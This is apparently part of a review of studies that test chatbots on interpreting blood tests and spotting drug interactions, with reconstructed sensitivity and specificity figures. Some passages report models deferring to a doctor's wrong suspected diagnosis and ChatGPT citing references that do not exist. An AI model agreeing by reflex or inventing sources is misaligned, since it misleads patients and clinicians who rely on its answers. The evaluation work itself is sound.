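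These win rates are weak evidence that the answers were right, because GPT-4 was judging a comparison that included its own answers, and the human answers were poor. The human answers averaged 90 words, against 333 for GPT-4, and some only told the person to see a doctor. Five medical experts also rated the answers to seven of the questions. They gave GPT-4 one of the top two marks for accuracy in 32 of 35 ratings, which is encouraging but covers only seven patients.

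The experts still found mistakes like those in the European test. One answer predicted diabetes from a high glucose although the HbA1c was normal, and another described a critically low iron level only as abnormal. But GPT-4 did well when a patient supplied more information. When one person with raised bilirubin and liver enzymes also mentioned yellow eyes and heavy drinking, GPT-4 used all of these details and suggested alcoholic liver disease, hepatitis, a blocked bile duct or liver cancer. When a question lacked such details, the models responded without follow-up questions about them.

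Chatbots do less well when compared with doctors. Meyer, Soleman, Riese and Streichert (2024) took 100 questions about blood counts that certified physicians had answered on an online health forum, and put them to the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Le Chat (made by the French company Mistral). Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *Faculty of Medicine and University Hospital Reports Findings in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints most of the abstract. Depending on the chatbot, 51% to 64% of answers were appropriate, and 22% to 33% made the patient's condition seem worse than it was. ChatGPT's rate of overestimation was 31%, a figure Meyer and colleagues cite in their later work on reference intervals. The physicians overestimated in only 1% of cases, according to Niu and colleagues.

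Some patients had not given reference intervals, so part of the overestimation may have come from chatbots recalling those ranges inconsistently. Caution may also have contributed. A chatbot that mentions every serious disease consistent with a mild abnormality will rarely miss one, but it will frighten many healthy people.

Niu and colleagues write that the chatbots outperformed the doctors in this study, but its abstract reports the opposite, and their own summary has the doctors ranked first in 60% of cases. The chatbots were better at sounding empathetic, which could make patients trust a wrong answer.

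Another podcast, Clinical Chemistry's *ChatGPT vs Medical Professional* (2024), discusses a study by Girton and colleagues in which reviewers tended to prefer ChatGPT's answers to those of medical professionals. The study used 49 laboratory questions from social media sites such as Reddit and Quora. Niu and colleagues report that the reviewers rated about half of the human answers "poor", compared with fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's. The two studies can both be right, because the result depends on which humans the chatbot is compared with. Strangers on social media may put in less effort or know less about laboratory tests than physicians on a medical forum.

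### A hundred real blood counts

A stronger study, *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models on separate tasks. It used 100 complete blood counts from real patients who had come to a hospital in Hangzhou, China, for the first time with a blood disease. A complete blood count measures red cells, white cells and platelets, and often gives the first sign of a blood disease.

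The researchers ran the test on 11 August 2025, days after the release of GPT-5. Grok 4, from xAI, and this version of DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, were at most a few months old. Each model received the full blood count with reference intervals and any alerts from the blood analyser. It was also given the patient's age, sex, main complaint and examination findings, and the disease the doctor initially suspected. The models had to reply in Chinese, in no more than 500 words and without disclaimers.

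The prompt included the four steps above and a fifth task, interpreting the machine's alerts. Four laboratory physicians marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. They recorded hallucinations and reasoning errors (conclusions without enough clinical justification).

| Task | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the machine's alerts | 12 hallucinations | No hallucinations | Minor misunderstandings about platelet counts |
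| Listing abnormal results | No hallucinations | No hallucinations | 1 hallucination |
| Relating them to each other | Reasoning errors | Reasoning errors | Reasoning errors |
| Proposing a diagnosis | Reasoning errors | Reasoning errors | Reasoning errors |
| Advising what to do | No reasoning errors | 9 reasoning errors | 1 reasoning error |

The physicians found only one hallucination in 300 lists of abnormal results, and it came from misreading the limit of a reference interval. Two years earlier, Hager and colleagues had found that Llama 2 models mislabelled a large share of results, so this is a big improvement, at least when the report supplies the intervals. The count may not include every mistake, because omitting an abnormal value is not a hallucination, and the physicians had no answer key for each case to check against.

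When relating results to each other, all three models sometimes inferred the state of a disease from one value without considering the rest of the clinical information. These errors carried over into the diagnoses, where the models stated that a disease had progressed with more certainty than guidelines support. The instructions may have contributed, since they banned disclaimers to get the most probable answer. A chatbot without that instruction might express more doubt.

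GPT-5's 12 hallucinations involved technical details of laboratory work. For example, it advised staff to correct white cell counts by hand, although modern machines do this automatically. It also mistook plasma cell percentages from a manual count for machine results. Such errors would mostly waste the laboratory's time and delay the report. A patient reading a chatbot's answer at home would rarely encounter them.

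Grok 4's nine errors in the advice matter more to patients. It gave general recommendations that did not fit the particular blood count. Experienced physicians scored Grok 4 below 3 out of 5 in 3.8% of their ratings on this task, the highest share the paper reports for any model and task. The word limit may have encouraged Grok 4 to shorten its advice. The limit also did not restrict the models quite equally, because DeepSeek R1 could work through a case at any length before writing its 500 words.

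The physicians rated DeepSeek R1 significantly higher than both other models on five of six qualities, including accuracy and clarity. But its diagnoses were no better than GPT-5's, with 92 of the 100 right on the first suggestion compared with GPT-5's 93. Experts may prefer an answer because it is clear and complete, even if its diagnosis is no more accurate. DeepSeek R1 may also have had an advantage in Chinese.

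Ye and colleagues suggest that laboratories could automate the listing of abnormal results, but that experts should review all alerts, diagnoses and advice the models produce.

### What the doctor's suspicion contributed

The researchers then repeated the diagnosis task, removing only the doctor's initial suspicion from the prompt. A model's answer counted as correct if its first suggestion matched the final diagnosis, which clinicians had made using World Health Organization criteria.

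| Cases out of 100 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the doctor's suspicion in the prompt | 93 | 89 | 92 |
| Correct without it | 79 | 72 | 77 |
| Difference | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Agreed with the doctor's suspicion when shown it | 91 | 96 | 80 |

Ye and colleagues take the drop as evidence that models need clinical context to interpret laboratory results. They cite Mario Plebani, a professor of laboratory medicine in Padua, who has called it "absurd" to expect AI to diagnose more accurately than trained clinicians from test results and reference intervals alone. Lippi and Plebani (2025), in *Lights and shadows of artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, argue that current systems cannot understand the context of data as a person does when interpreting it. They add that fixed patterns are unreliable because one disease can produce very different laboratory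 results in different patients.

Another explanation is that the doctor's suspected diagnosis gave away the answer, since a model can score a point by repeating the diagnosis when it is correct. The models that weren't given it still had the test results and the patient's complaint, examination findings, age and sex.

The figures in the table imply that the doctor's suspicion was correct in 85 to 88 of the 100 cases. Grok 4's answer matched the suspicion in 96 cases and the final diagnosis in 89. It must therefore have matched both in at least 85 cases (96 + 89 − 100), and in all of these the suspicion was correct. DeepSeek R1's answer matched the suspicion in 80 cases. In the other 20, the suspicion could be correct only if DeepSeek R1 was wrong, and it was wrong in just 8 cases overall, so the suspicion was correct in at most 88 cases.

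A program that copied the doctor's suspicion would have scored between 85% and 88%. The three models scored between 89% and 93% when they had the suspicion, so they added only a little to it. Without it, all three did worse than the doctor. The 85% to 88% range assumes that a match always means exactly the same diagnosis. If the graders accepted "leukaemia" as a match for one particular type of leukaemia, the true figure could fall outside that range.

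DeepSeek R1 was right in at least 12 cases where its answer differed from the doctor's suspicion, because it either rejected the suspicion or named a more specific disease. Grok 4 was more influenced by the doctor's suspicion and repeated a wrong one at least seven times. Ye and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A model that tends to agree with the doctor is least useful as a second opinion when the doctor is wrong.

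The researchers' interpretation still has some merit. A doctor who has met the patient may base a suspicion on information that never reached the prompt, such as the patient's history or appearance. The suspicion then summarizes real context, and laboratory specialists often receive one with a test request. But the experiment cannot separate the benefit of this information from the benefit of seeing a probable answer. Researchers could do so by removing the complaint and examination findings while keeping the suspicion, or by giving the models a deliberately false one.

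So the fall of 14 to 17 points is good evidence that a doctor's opinion helps a model, but weaker evidence that context helps in general. Better evidence for context comes from individual cases, such as the patient whose yellow eyes and drinking helped GPT-4 explain liver results. Lippi and Plebani cite a trial in which a language model alone scored a median of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for doctors who used the model and 74% for doctors who didn't. The trial used written cases that already contained the relevant history, so it does not contradict Plebani, but it suggests that models can use context well when someone else has collected it.

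### How the choice of patients affects the scores

The 100 patients were easier to diagnose than a typical group. The researchers began with 449 patients, kept the 220 whose blood counts showed a characteristic abnormal pattern, and drew the final 100 from these. They left out people with normal counts and those with subtle changes, as in early lymphoma. Even the lower scores of 72% to 79% are therefore probably higher than they would be across all patients with blood diseases.

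Three diseases made up almost half of the cases. Immune thrombocytopenia, which causes a low platelet count, accounted for 23. Another 13 patients had essential thrombocythaemia, which causes a very high one, and 12 had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, in which the count of one type of white cell stays high. Only four had iron deficiency anaemia and one had thalassaemia. A family doctor would see far more iron deficiency and far less leukaemia.

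More importantly, every patient had a blood disease, so the study could not measure how often a model would diagnose one in a healthy person with a slightly abnormal count. Such people are common among those who ask chatbots about their results. A model that scored 93% on the patients in Hangzhou could therefore still alarm many healthy users. The forum study suggests that older chatbots frequently raised false alarms.

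### Reasoning about causes

Using context also requires knowing how a patient's circumstances affect a result. Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, tested this with 99 questions about eight blood tests. The questions involved factors such as age, smoking, obesity and medication, and fell equally into three types:

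- Association questions ask whether two things tend to occur together, such as whether a 68-year-old woman who smokes has a higher HbA1c than a 30-year-old woman who does not.
- Intervention questions ask what a change would do, such as how a patient's HbA1c would respond if she stopped smoking.
- Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether her HbA1c would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked.

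The researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that works through intermediate steps, and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Four people with medical training judged whether each answer was correct. The two models together gave 66 answers for each type of question.

| Type of question | Answers that most raters judged correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 45 of 66 | 68% |
| Intervention | 60 of 66 | 91% |
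| Counterfactual | 54 of 66 | 82% |

In many of the other cases, the raters were evenly split. Overall, they judged o1 somewhat better than Llama 3.2. Its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.80, compared with 0.73 for Llama 3.2, and its sensitivity was 0.90, compared with 0.84.

The specificity figures are less trustworthy. They are 0.93 for o1 and 0.80 for Llama 3.2 in the abstract, but 0.70 and 0.62 in the detailed results. According to the abstract, both models also did worst on counterfactual questions, but the raters' majority verdicts were least favourable on association questions.

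Wording made some answers look more different than they were. When asked about the patient who had never smoked, o1 answered "altered outcome" and Llama 3.2 answered "decrease", but both explained that her HbA1c would probably have been lower. Vague labels like "altered outcome" also reduced agreement.

Most of these questions tested general medical knowledge. A model may correctly state that smoking tends to raise HbA1c without being able to identify why one patient's result is 8.2, since diet, exercise and inherited risk could all contribute. Nobody can check what that patient's result would have been had they never smoked, so an answer counts as "correct" here if experts find it plausible. Each question also concerned a single test, so the study did not examine whether the models could relate several abnormal results to a common cause.

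### Why examination scores are higher

Exam questions give a model the relevant facts and often a list of possible answers. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Performance of Advanced Large Language Models in Laboratory Medicine*, tested 12 models in early 2025 on 320 five-option multiple-choice questions from Korean exams for doctors training in laboratory medicine. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored highest at 80.0%, followed by GPT-4.5 at 77.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 74.1%. The 12 models averaged 65.7%, compared with about 20% expected from guessing.

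The models did worse on questions that more trainees got wrong. Their average score fell from 78.0% on the easiest group to 45.1% on questions that fewer than 30% of trainees had answered correctly. Most wrong answers came from faulty reasoning, but some came from misreading images.

The three leading models scored higher than the average trainee in every subject except transfusion medicine, where GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.9% and 50.0%. Many of their mistakes there came from a lack of information about Korean rules and practices. Models that score well overall may therefore give unsuitable advice on procedures that vary between countries.

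The three leading models averaged 84.4% on the questions about blood diseases. The newer GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 got only 72% to 79% of the diagnoses right in Hangzhou when they weren't given the doctor's suspected diagnosis. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder real reports are. But a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, much as the doctor's suspicion usually included the correct diagnosis in Hangzhou. Jung and colleagues caution that high exam scores don't establish competence with real patients, whose information may be incomplete or contradictory.

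Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), published in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* in September, makes the comparison more directly by using both formats on the same cases. The study gave three models from late 2025 all 100 cases from a textbook for medical students and junior doctors. Each case included the patient's history, examination findings and first test results. The models answered the textbook's open questions, which two experts graded, and then five multiple-choice questions per case.

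| Measure | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Main diagnosis fully correct in open answers | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Open answers with clearly unsafe advice or advice against guidelines | 2% | 4% | 5% |

The models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the multiple-choice questions than on open diagnosis. Having options to choose from probably explains part of this difference. The questions also covered topics other than diagnosis, such as which test to order next, and some of these may have been easier.

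The figures for unsafe advice are low, but they include only obvious problems. They could leave out answers that recommended too many tests or failed to convey urgency, and lack of urgency was GPT-4's most dangerous fault in 2023. The experts also gave each answer a graded safety score, which could reflect milder failings.

These models were newer than those tested in Hangzhou, but the cases were less like clinical practice. Only 32 of the 100 cases came from the textbook's laboratory medicine section, and 20 came from its section on blood diseases. The others concerned tissue samples and infections, and the models were given written descriptions without images. The book and its answers were already in print, so some of the cases may have been in the models' training data. Each model answered each case only once.

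None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The textbook results suggest that the models of late 2025 could usually identify the diagnosis when a case contained the necessary facts. Textbook cases include those facts by design, but patients who paste in a blood report may not know which symptoms or medicines to mention, and the models' replies in the Yahoo! study did not include questions about them.

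## Detecting an interaction between two named drugs

The simplest way to ask about an interaction is to name two drugs and ask whether they are safe together. The model doesn't have to read a patient history or search a long medication list, and a pharmacist could look up the same pair in an interaction checker. A model can still miss a real interaction or warn about a harmless pair. A test can only reveal false warnings if it includes harmless pairs, and some of the highest published scores come from tests without any.

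### Forty known interactions

*The Capability of ChatGPT in Predicting and Explaining Common Drug-Drug Interactions* (Juhi, Pipil and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT on 40 pairs of drugs in February and March 2023. For each pair, the researchers first asked "can I take X and Y together?" and then "why should I not take X and Y together?" Two pharmacologists checked the answers against a standard handbook of interactions.

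ChatGPT answered each question correctly in 39 of the 40 cases. The pharmacologists judged about half of the correct answers inconclusive because those answers did not make clear why the patient should avoid the combination.

The 40 pairs came from an earlier test of interaction checkers, and Juhi and colleagues describe all of them as interactions. If so, a program that always answered "no" would have scored 40 out of 40, one more than ChatGPT. With no harmless pairs, the study could measure sensitivity but not specificity, and any program's PPV would have been 100%. The sensitivity estimate is also imprecise, since 39 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 87% to almost 100%.

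The second question, which asked why the drugs should not be taken together, also revealed the answer to the first. In the one case where ChatGPT got the first question wrong, it withdrew its answer when asked the second. That could be useful self-correction, or ChatGPT may simply have accepted the question's premise. The researchers could have tested this by asking why a dangerous pair was safe and checking whether ChatGPT withdrew a correct warning.

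The answers were also hard to read. On average they required about 15 years of schooling, while US health bodies recommend writing for patients at a sixth-grade level (about age 12). When the researchers asked for a clearer explanation of one interaction, the reading level barely changed. It fell to about tenth grade only when they asked for a version a sixth-grader could understand.

Sensitivity means little by itself, because a model that always warns of an interaction would get a perfect score on a list made up only of interactions. In *ColdDDI* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-14B detected at least 98% of interactions in each of five versions of a test, while Gemma-3-12B detected no more than 0.1% in any version. The most likely explanation is that each model gave nearly the same answer to every pair. A smaller Qwen model detected almost all the interactions in three versions and none in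 another.

*MedGuardBench* (2026) includes harmless pairs for this reason. A third of its 750 drug pairs, which come from a public interaction database, do not interact. The benchmark leaves out minor interactions, so its pairs should be easier to classify than those in ordinary prescriptions. Qwen models without extra training largely failed the benchmark as a whole, which also covers hazards such as alcohol and kidney disease. MedGemma, the medical model that did badly at comparing vital signs with thresholds, did better.

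### Four chatbots and 255 pairs

Al-Ashwal and colleagues' *Evaluating the Sensitivity, Specificity, and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing AI* (2023) is the most informative early study because most of its drug pairs were harmless. The researchers paired two antibiotics (clarithromycin and azithromycin) and three newer diabetes drugs (canagliflozin, dapagliflozin and empagliflozin) each with 51 of the most commonly prescribed drugs, which gave 255 pairs.

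In May 2023 the researchers asked ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard about every drug pair. The chatbots had to choose which of five options best described each interaction: contraindicated, major, moderate, minor or no known interaction. The researchers counted the first three as an interaction and the other two as none. They applied the same rule to two interaction checkers, the subscription-based Micromedex and the free Drugs.com.

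Against Micromedex, GPT-3.5 had a specificity of 0.372 and an accuracy of 0.469, both the lowest of the four chatbots. Micromedex listed 47 of the pairs as interactions, leaving about 208 that it did not. A specificity of 0.372 means that GPT-3.5 correctly judged about 77 of those 208 not to interact and wrongly flagged the other 130 or so. An accuracy of 0.469 means that about 119 of its answers were right in total, so it caught about 42 (119 − 77) of the 47 interactions.

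| | Micromedex: interaction | Micromedex: none or minor |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5 flags the pair** | 42 | 130 |
| **GPT-3.5 does not flag it** | 5 | 77 |

The counts add up to 254, so one answer may be missing from the published rates. The same calculation with the Drugs.com figures also gives 172 alarms, which suggests the reconstruction is close.

GPT-3.5 detected 42 of the 47 interactions (89%), but only 42 of the 172 pairs it flagged interacted. A flag raised the probability of an interaction only from 18% to 24%. The absence of a flag was more informative, lowering the probability to 6%.

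The format of the question may have encouraged false alarms. Three of the five options counted as an interaction, so picking an option at random would flag 60% of pairs and correctly clear 40% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5's specificity was slightly below that 40%. Its answers did reflect some information about the drugs, since it caught more than the 60% of interactions that random picking would have caught.

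By Micromedex's ratings, a program that never flagged an interaction would have been about 82% accurate, compared with 78.8% for Bing, the most accurate of the four chatbots.

All four chatbots did better when the researchers used Drugs.com as the reference standard. Drugs.com listed 79 interactions among the same pairs. Scores depend on the database because databases disagree about which interactions matter. The table gives results for three of the chatbots, with some figures calculated from the published ones. A pair that Bing could not classify counts as "no interaction".

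| Compared with Drugs.com | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bing | Never flagging anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 75% | 89% | 0% |
| Specificity | 39% | 52% | 89% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 53% | 59% | 89% | 69% |
| Alarms that were right | 65 of 172 | 59 of 143 | 70 of 89 | No alarms |

The paper gives GPT-4's specificity as 0.389, which cannot be correct. With that specificity, even a model that detected every interaction would have an accuracy of only 0.578, which is below the published 0.592. The specificity of 52% in the table fits GPT-4's other results.

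GPT-4 was therefore less prone to false alarms than GPT-3.5, but it missed 20 of the 79 interactions, compared with 14 for GPT-3.5. Some of the improvement came from flagging fewer pairs overall, including pairs that do interact.

### False alarms about clarithromycin

GPT-3.5 raised a false alarm on almost every harmless pair that included clarithromycin. Judged against Drugs.com, it correctly identified 1 of 25 such pairs as harmless (specificity 0.040), compared with 27 of 41 for azithromycin (0.659). The two antibiotics belong to the same class and treat many of the same infections, but clarithromycin strongly blocks the enzyme CYP3A4 and azithromycin does not.

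Al-Ashwal and colleagues suggest that the training text is responsible. Much of the writing about clarithromycin and other drugs concerns its many interactions, so a model could learn to associate the name with a warning. GPT-3.5's answers seem to have depended more on clarithromycin itself than on the drug paired with it. Assessing the pair also requires considering how the body clears the other drug, because blocking CYP3A4 has little effect on a drug cleared by another route.

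GPT-4 had a higher specificity than GPT-3.5 on clarithromycin (0.360) but a slightly lower one on azithromycin (0.634). It still wrongly flagged about 16 of the 25 harmless clarithromycin pairs.

Some of these "false" alarms may have been reasonable, because a checker may not list every interaction and a cautious pharmacist might mention one that the database rates as minor. Such cases are unlikely to explain 24 false alarms out of 25. A patient who believes a false alarm may stop taking a medicine they need, and a doctor may switch to an antibiotic that works less well. Clinicians who see many false alarms are also likely to develop the alert fatigue that interaction checkers cause.

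### Why Bing agreed with Drugs.com

Bing and ChatGPT ran on similar language models, but Bing could search the web. ChatGPT could not in this study, because the researchers did not use the browsing plugin then available for GPT-4. Bing cited Drugs.com directly in many of its answers.

Bing was therefore often reading from the source that the researchers used to grade its answers. Its 89% accuracy reflects how well it found and copied entries more than what it knew about drugs. Micromedex, which Bing could not read without a subscription, provides a fairer comparison. Of the 89 pairs Bing flagged, 70 were interactions according to Drugs.com, but only 41 were according to Micromedex.

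Someone who wants an answer is right to look it up in a good source, as a pharmacist does. But using Bing to read Drugs.com was less reliable than opening the site. Bing gave 19 warnings that Drugs.com did not support and failed to classify 75 of the 255 pairs, whereas Drugs.com gave a result for all of them.

Those 75 unanswered questions affect Bing's score. In some, Bing reported finding evidence of an interaction but could not place it in one of the five categories. In others, it found nothing specific or declined to help. The researchers analysed the results twice, first without these pairs and then counting them as "no interaction".

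| Bing compared with Micromedex | Unanswered pairs left out | Unanswered pairs counted as "no interaction" |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 180 | 255 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 87% |
| Specificity | 65% | 77% |

Micromedex listed no interaction for 71 of the 75, so counting them all as "no interaction" gave Bing 71 extra correct answers and four extra misses. The 71 correct answers are generous to Bing, because it had not told the user that any of those combinations were safe. Counting the other four as misses is harsh, because a patient who gets no answer may ask a pharmacist, while one who is wrongly told there is no interaction probably won't.

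Bard left only 15 pairs unclassified, but these were more likely to be interactions than the pairs Bing left unclassified. Bard's sensitivity against Drugs.com was 95.6% with the 15 pairs excluded, which fits the other counts only if 11 of them were interactions. Counting those 11 as misses lowers Bard's sensitivity to 82%, the same as GPT-3.5's.

### A missed interaction: Paxlovid and verapamil

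False alarms were GPT-3.5's main problem in the 255-pair study, but a missed interaction can do more harm. Pharmacists at Long Island University found that the free version of ChatGPT missed one when they gave it real questions from their college's drug information service. They presented the results at a professional meeting in December 2023 (American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, 2023). The journal version is Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan's *Appropriateness of ChatGPT as a resource for medication-related questions* (2024).

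One question was whether Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, interacts with verapamil, which lowers blood pressure. ChatGPT replied that no interactions had been reported, but the combination can lower blood pressure too far.

Paxlovid contains two drugs, nirmatrelvir and ritonavir. Nirmatrelvir stops the virus from multiplying, but the enzyme CYP3A breaks it down. Ritonavir blocks that enzyme so that nirmatrelvir stays in the body longer. CYP3A also breaks down verapamil, so verapamil builds up when a patient who takes it daily starts Paxlovid, just as simvastatin builds up when taken with clarithromycin.

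Verapamil relaxes blood vessels, so too much of it can cause dizziness, fainting and falls. It also slows the heart, as do beta-blockers. Saedder, Thomsen and colleagues (2019), in *Heart insufficiency after combination of verapamil and metoprolol*, report that a patient died after taking verapamil with a beta-blocker. They warn that the combination can slow the heartbeat, block the electrical signal between the heart's chambers and weaken the heart's contractions.

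*Profound Synergistic Bradycardia* describes a drop in heart rate and blood pressure in a patient who took Paxlovid with diltiazem, a close relative of verapamil. Ritonavir also slows the breakdown of two other heart drugs the patient was taking, ranolazine and metoprolol, so the case does not show what Paxlovid would do with diltiazem alone.

Patients can sometimes take Paxlovid and verapamil together. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Paxlovid, revised in February 2025, lists verapamil among the drugs that call for caution, monitoring and possibly a lower dose. The label rules out simvastatin during Paxlovid treatment. It also lists calcium channel blockers, the class that includes verapamil and diltiazem, as the second most common group of drugs involved in serious reactions with Paxlovid. A good answer would have told the user to ask a doctor about reducing the verapamil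 and checking blood pressure during the five-day course, but ChatGPT's answer gave the user no reason to do either.

The age of the training text is one possible cause. Juhi and colleagues note that the ChatGPT of early 2023 had learned from data up to 2021, and Paxlovid was a very new drug. But ritonavir, one of its ingredients, had been used against HIV since the 1990s, and its effect on CYP3A was well known. A pharmacist who had never seen a report about Paxlovid and verapamil could have predicted the interaction from the ingredients. "No interactions reported" is ambiguous, like an empty result from an interaction checker, and a patient can easily take it to mean that the pair is safe.

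The pharmacists judged only 10 of ChatGPT's 39 answers satisfactory. The other 29 were inaccurate, were incomplete or did not address the question, and some had more than one fault. The questions covered many aspects of medicines, so the result is not an error rate for interactions alone. They were also harder than a typical patient's question, because people had sent them to a specialist service. When the pharmacists asked for references, ChatGPT supplied them in only eight answers, and all eight included references that did not exist.

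### GPT-5 and drugs used around surgery

Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, tested the free version of GPT-5 on 5 October 2025 with 40 short descriptions of invented patients awaiting surgery, most of them elderly. In a typical case, a 78-year-old woman taking the antidepressant sertraline receives the painkiller fentanyl for a hip replacement. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, generated the cases, and an anaesthetist reviewed them.

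Most cases named two drugs and a few named three. The researchers asked GPT-5 whether there were "any clinically relevant drug interactions or perioperative concerns" and how to manage them. They used Lexicomp as the reference standard and counted grades C, D and X as interactions. An answer was correct only if it covered every interaction in the case and gave suitable advice.

GPT-5 got 39 of the 40 cases right in the first run and 37 in a second run later that day, or 76 of 80 answers. None of the four wrong answers missed the danger completely:

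- For escitalopram and omeprazole, GPT-5 left out Lexicomp's advice on managing the combination, such as changing the stomach medicine or the dose.
- For warfarin, citalopram and propofol, it omitted propofol's possible effect on heart rhythm.
- For duloxetine and morphine, it did not mention that both can lower blood pressure.
- For fluoxetine and methadone, it did not mention that fluoxetine affects how the body breaks down methadone.

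Like the answer about Paxlovid and verapamil, the one about fluoxetine and methadone missed a pharmacokinetic interaction.

GPT-5 got each of these four cases right in the other run, so it was correct both times on 36 of the 40 cases. Someone who asked only once about any of the other four could have received a right or a wrong answer. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 99% for the sensitivity, but the real uncertainty is probably greater because the calculation treats the 80 answers as independent when they came from the same 40 cases.

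Like the 2023 test of 40 pairs, this one included no harmless combinations. When GPT-5 warned about something that Lexicomp did not list, the researchers recorded it separately rather than as an error. Some of these additions may have been useful, such as its suggestion of careful dosing and monitoring if the doctor could not avoid combining tramadol and propofol. But the results do not show how often GPT-5 would give an unnecessary warning before an operation.

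### Kidney transplant drugs

After a kidney transplant, patients take drugs such as tacrolimus to stop the immune system from rejecting the organ. The gap between too little and too much is narrow. *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?* (Kudaş, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude in November 2025 with 150 questions about these drugs. About a quarter of the questions concerned major interactions. Two pharmacists and a doctor graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

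The graders gave full marks only to answers that were correct and specific enough to act on. Advice to "monitor levels" without stating whether the level would rise or fall got a middle mark. On the interaction questions, GPT-5.1 earned full marks for 35 of 37 answers (95%), GPT-4.1 for 87%, and Gemini and Claude for 84% each. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

Each model made only two to seven outright errors across all 150 questions, but some of these concerned the direction of an interaction. The antifungal fluconazole slows the breakdown of tacrolimus, so tacrolimus levels rise and the patient may need a lower dose. If a model answered that the levels fall, a doctor could raise the dose, which may be toxic to the transplanted kidney. A study that asked only whether the two drugs interact would have counted this answer as correct.

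The paper's exact figures are hard to trust. In the list of limitations, Kudaş calls GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 "simulated next-generation models", although OpenAI had released both by November 2025, so it is unclear what was tested. Kudaş does not give version numbers for Gemini and Claude. For two of the models, the question counts by topic add up to 152 instead of 150.

### Comparing older and newer models

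Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more sensitive than earlier versions of ChatGPT, but the published scores alone don't establish this. ChatGPT got 97.5% of 40 known interactions right in early 2023, and GPT-5 got 95% of its answers right in late 2025. The lower score doesn't show that ChatGPT had become worse, because the later test was harder to pass.

| Study | Model | Harmless pairs | What counted as correct | Result |
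|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juhi and colleagues | ChatGPT, early 2023 | None | A correct answer, even if vague | 39 of 40 |
| Al-Ashwal and colleagues | GPT-3.5, May 2023 | 176 of 255, by Drugs.com | Same side of the line between minor and moderate | 53% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5, October 2025 | None | Every listed interaction, with suitable advice | 76 of 80 |
| Kudaş | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | None described | Correct and specific enough to act on | 35 of 37 |

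The explanations have probably improved. In 2023, half of ChatGPT's correct answers did not clearly explain the problem, while GPT-5 usually described the interaction and how to manage it. Different experts graded the two sets of answers by different rules, but the later rules were stricter, so the grading is unlikely to explain the apparent improvement.

It is harder to tell whether false alarms have become less common. The only direct comparison among these studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same 255 pairs, and specificity was 39% for GPT-3.5 and about 52% for GPT-4. The two later studies did not measure specificity. Al-Ashwal and colleagues published their raw data, so researchers could test a current model on the same pairs. They would need to switch off web search to test what the model itself has learned.

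Researchers have also run small tests on newer models. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, Isleyen and Aydemir (2026) put 36 questions about drugs used in oral surgery to ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Interactions were one of five topics, so the test had too few questions about them to give a useful error rate.

All the scores in the table also depend on someone asking about the drugs. GPT-3.5, which raised so many false alarms on named pairs, missed about three-quarters of the interactions in a study of hospital patients that Lee and colleagues cite. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested models on 1,380 interactions that arose within simulated consultations. The best model reported, DeepSeek-R1, was right in 38% of these cases and GPT-4 in 30%. Both the task and the scoring differed from those for named pairs, so the gap doesn't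 measure how much harder it is to notice an interaction unprompted. But a high score on named pairs is weak evidence that a model will mention a dangerous combination when the user hasn't asked about it.

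## Screening a patient's full medication list

Many patients don't know which two of their medicines to ask about, so someone has to check the whole list. A model given that list has to find the interactions itself and decide which ones to mention. GPT-3.5 warned about far too many pairs when researchers asked about two named drugs, but it tended to miss interactions when given hospital patients' full medication lists.

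### Why a list is harder than a pair

A list of n drugs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of eight contains 28. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives averages of four to seven medicines for outpatients and seven to 15 for hospital patients.

False alarms become more likely as a medication list gets longer, just as chance abnormal results do with a longer blood panel. The table shows this effect for a hypothetical model that correctly clears 95% of harmless pairs, using lists with no interactions. It assumes that errors on different pairs are independent.

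| Drugs on the list | Pairs | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 8 | 28 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 12 | 66 | 3.3 | 97% |
| 15 | 105 | 5.3 | 99.5% |

When Al-Ashwal and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on named drug pairs, it correctly identified only 39% of the pairs that were harmless by Drugs.com's standard. At that rate, it would give about 17 false warnings for a list of eight drugs whose 28 possible pairs were all harmless.

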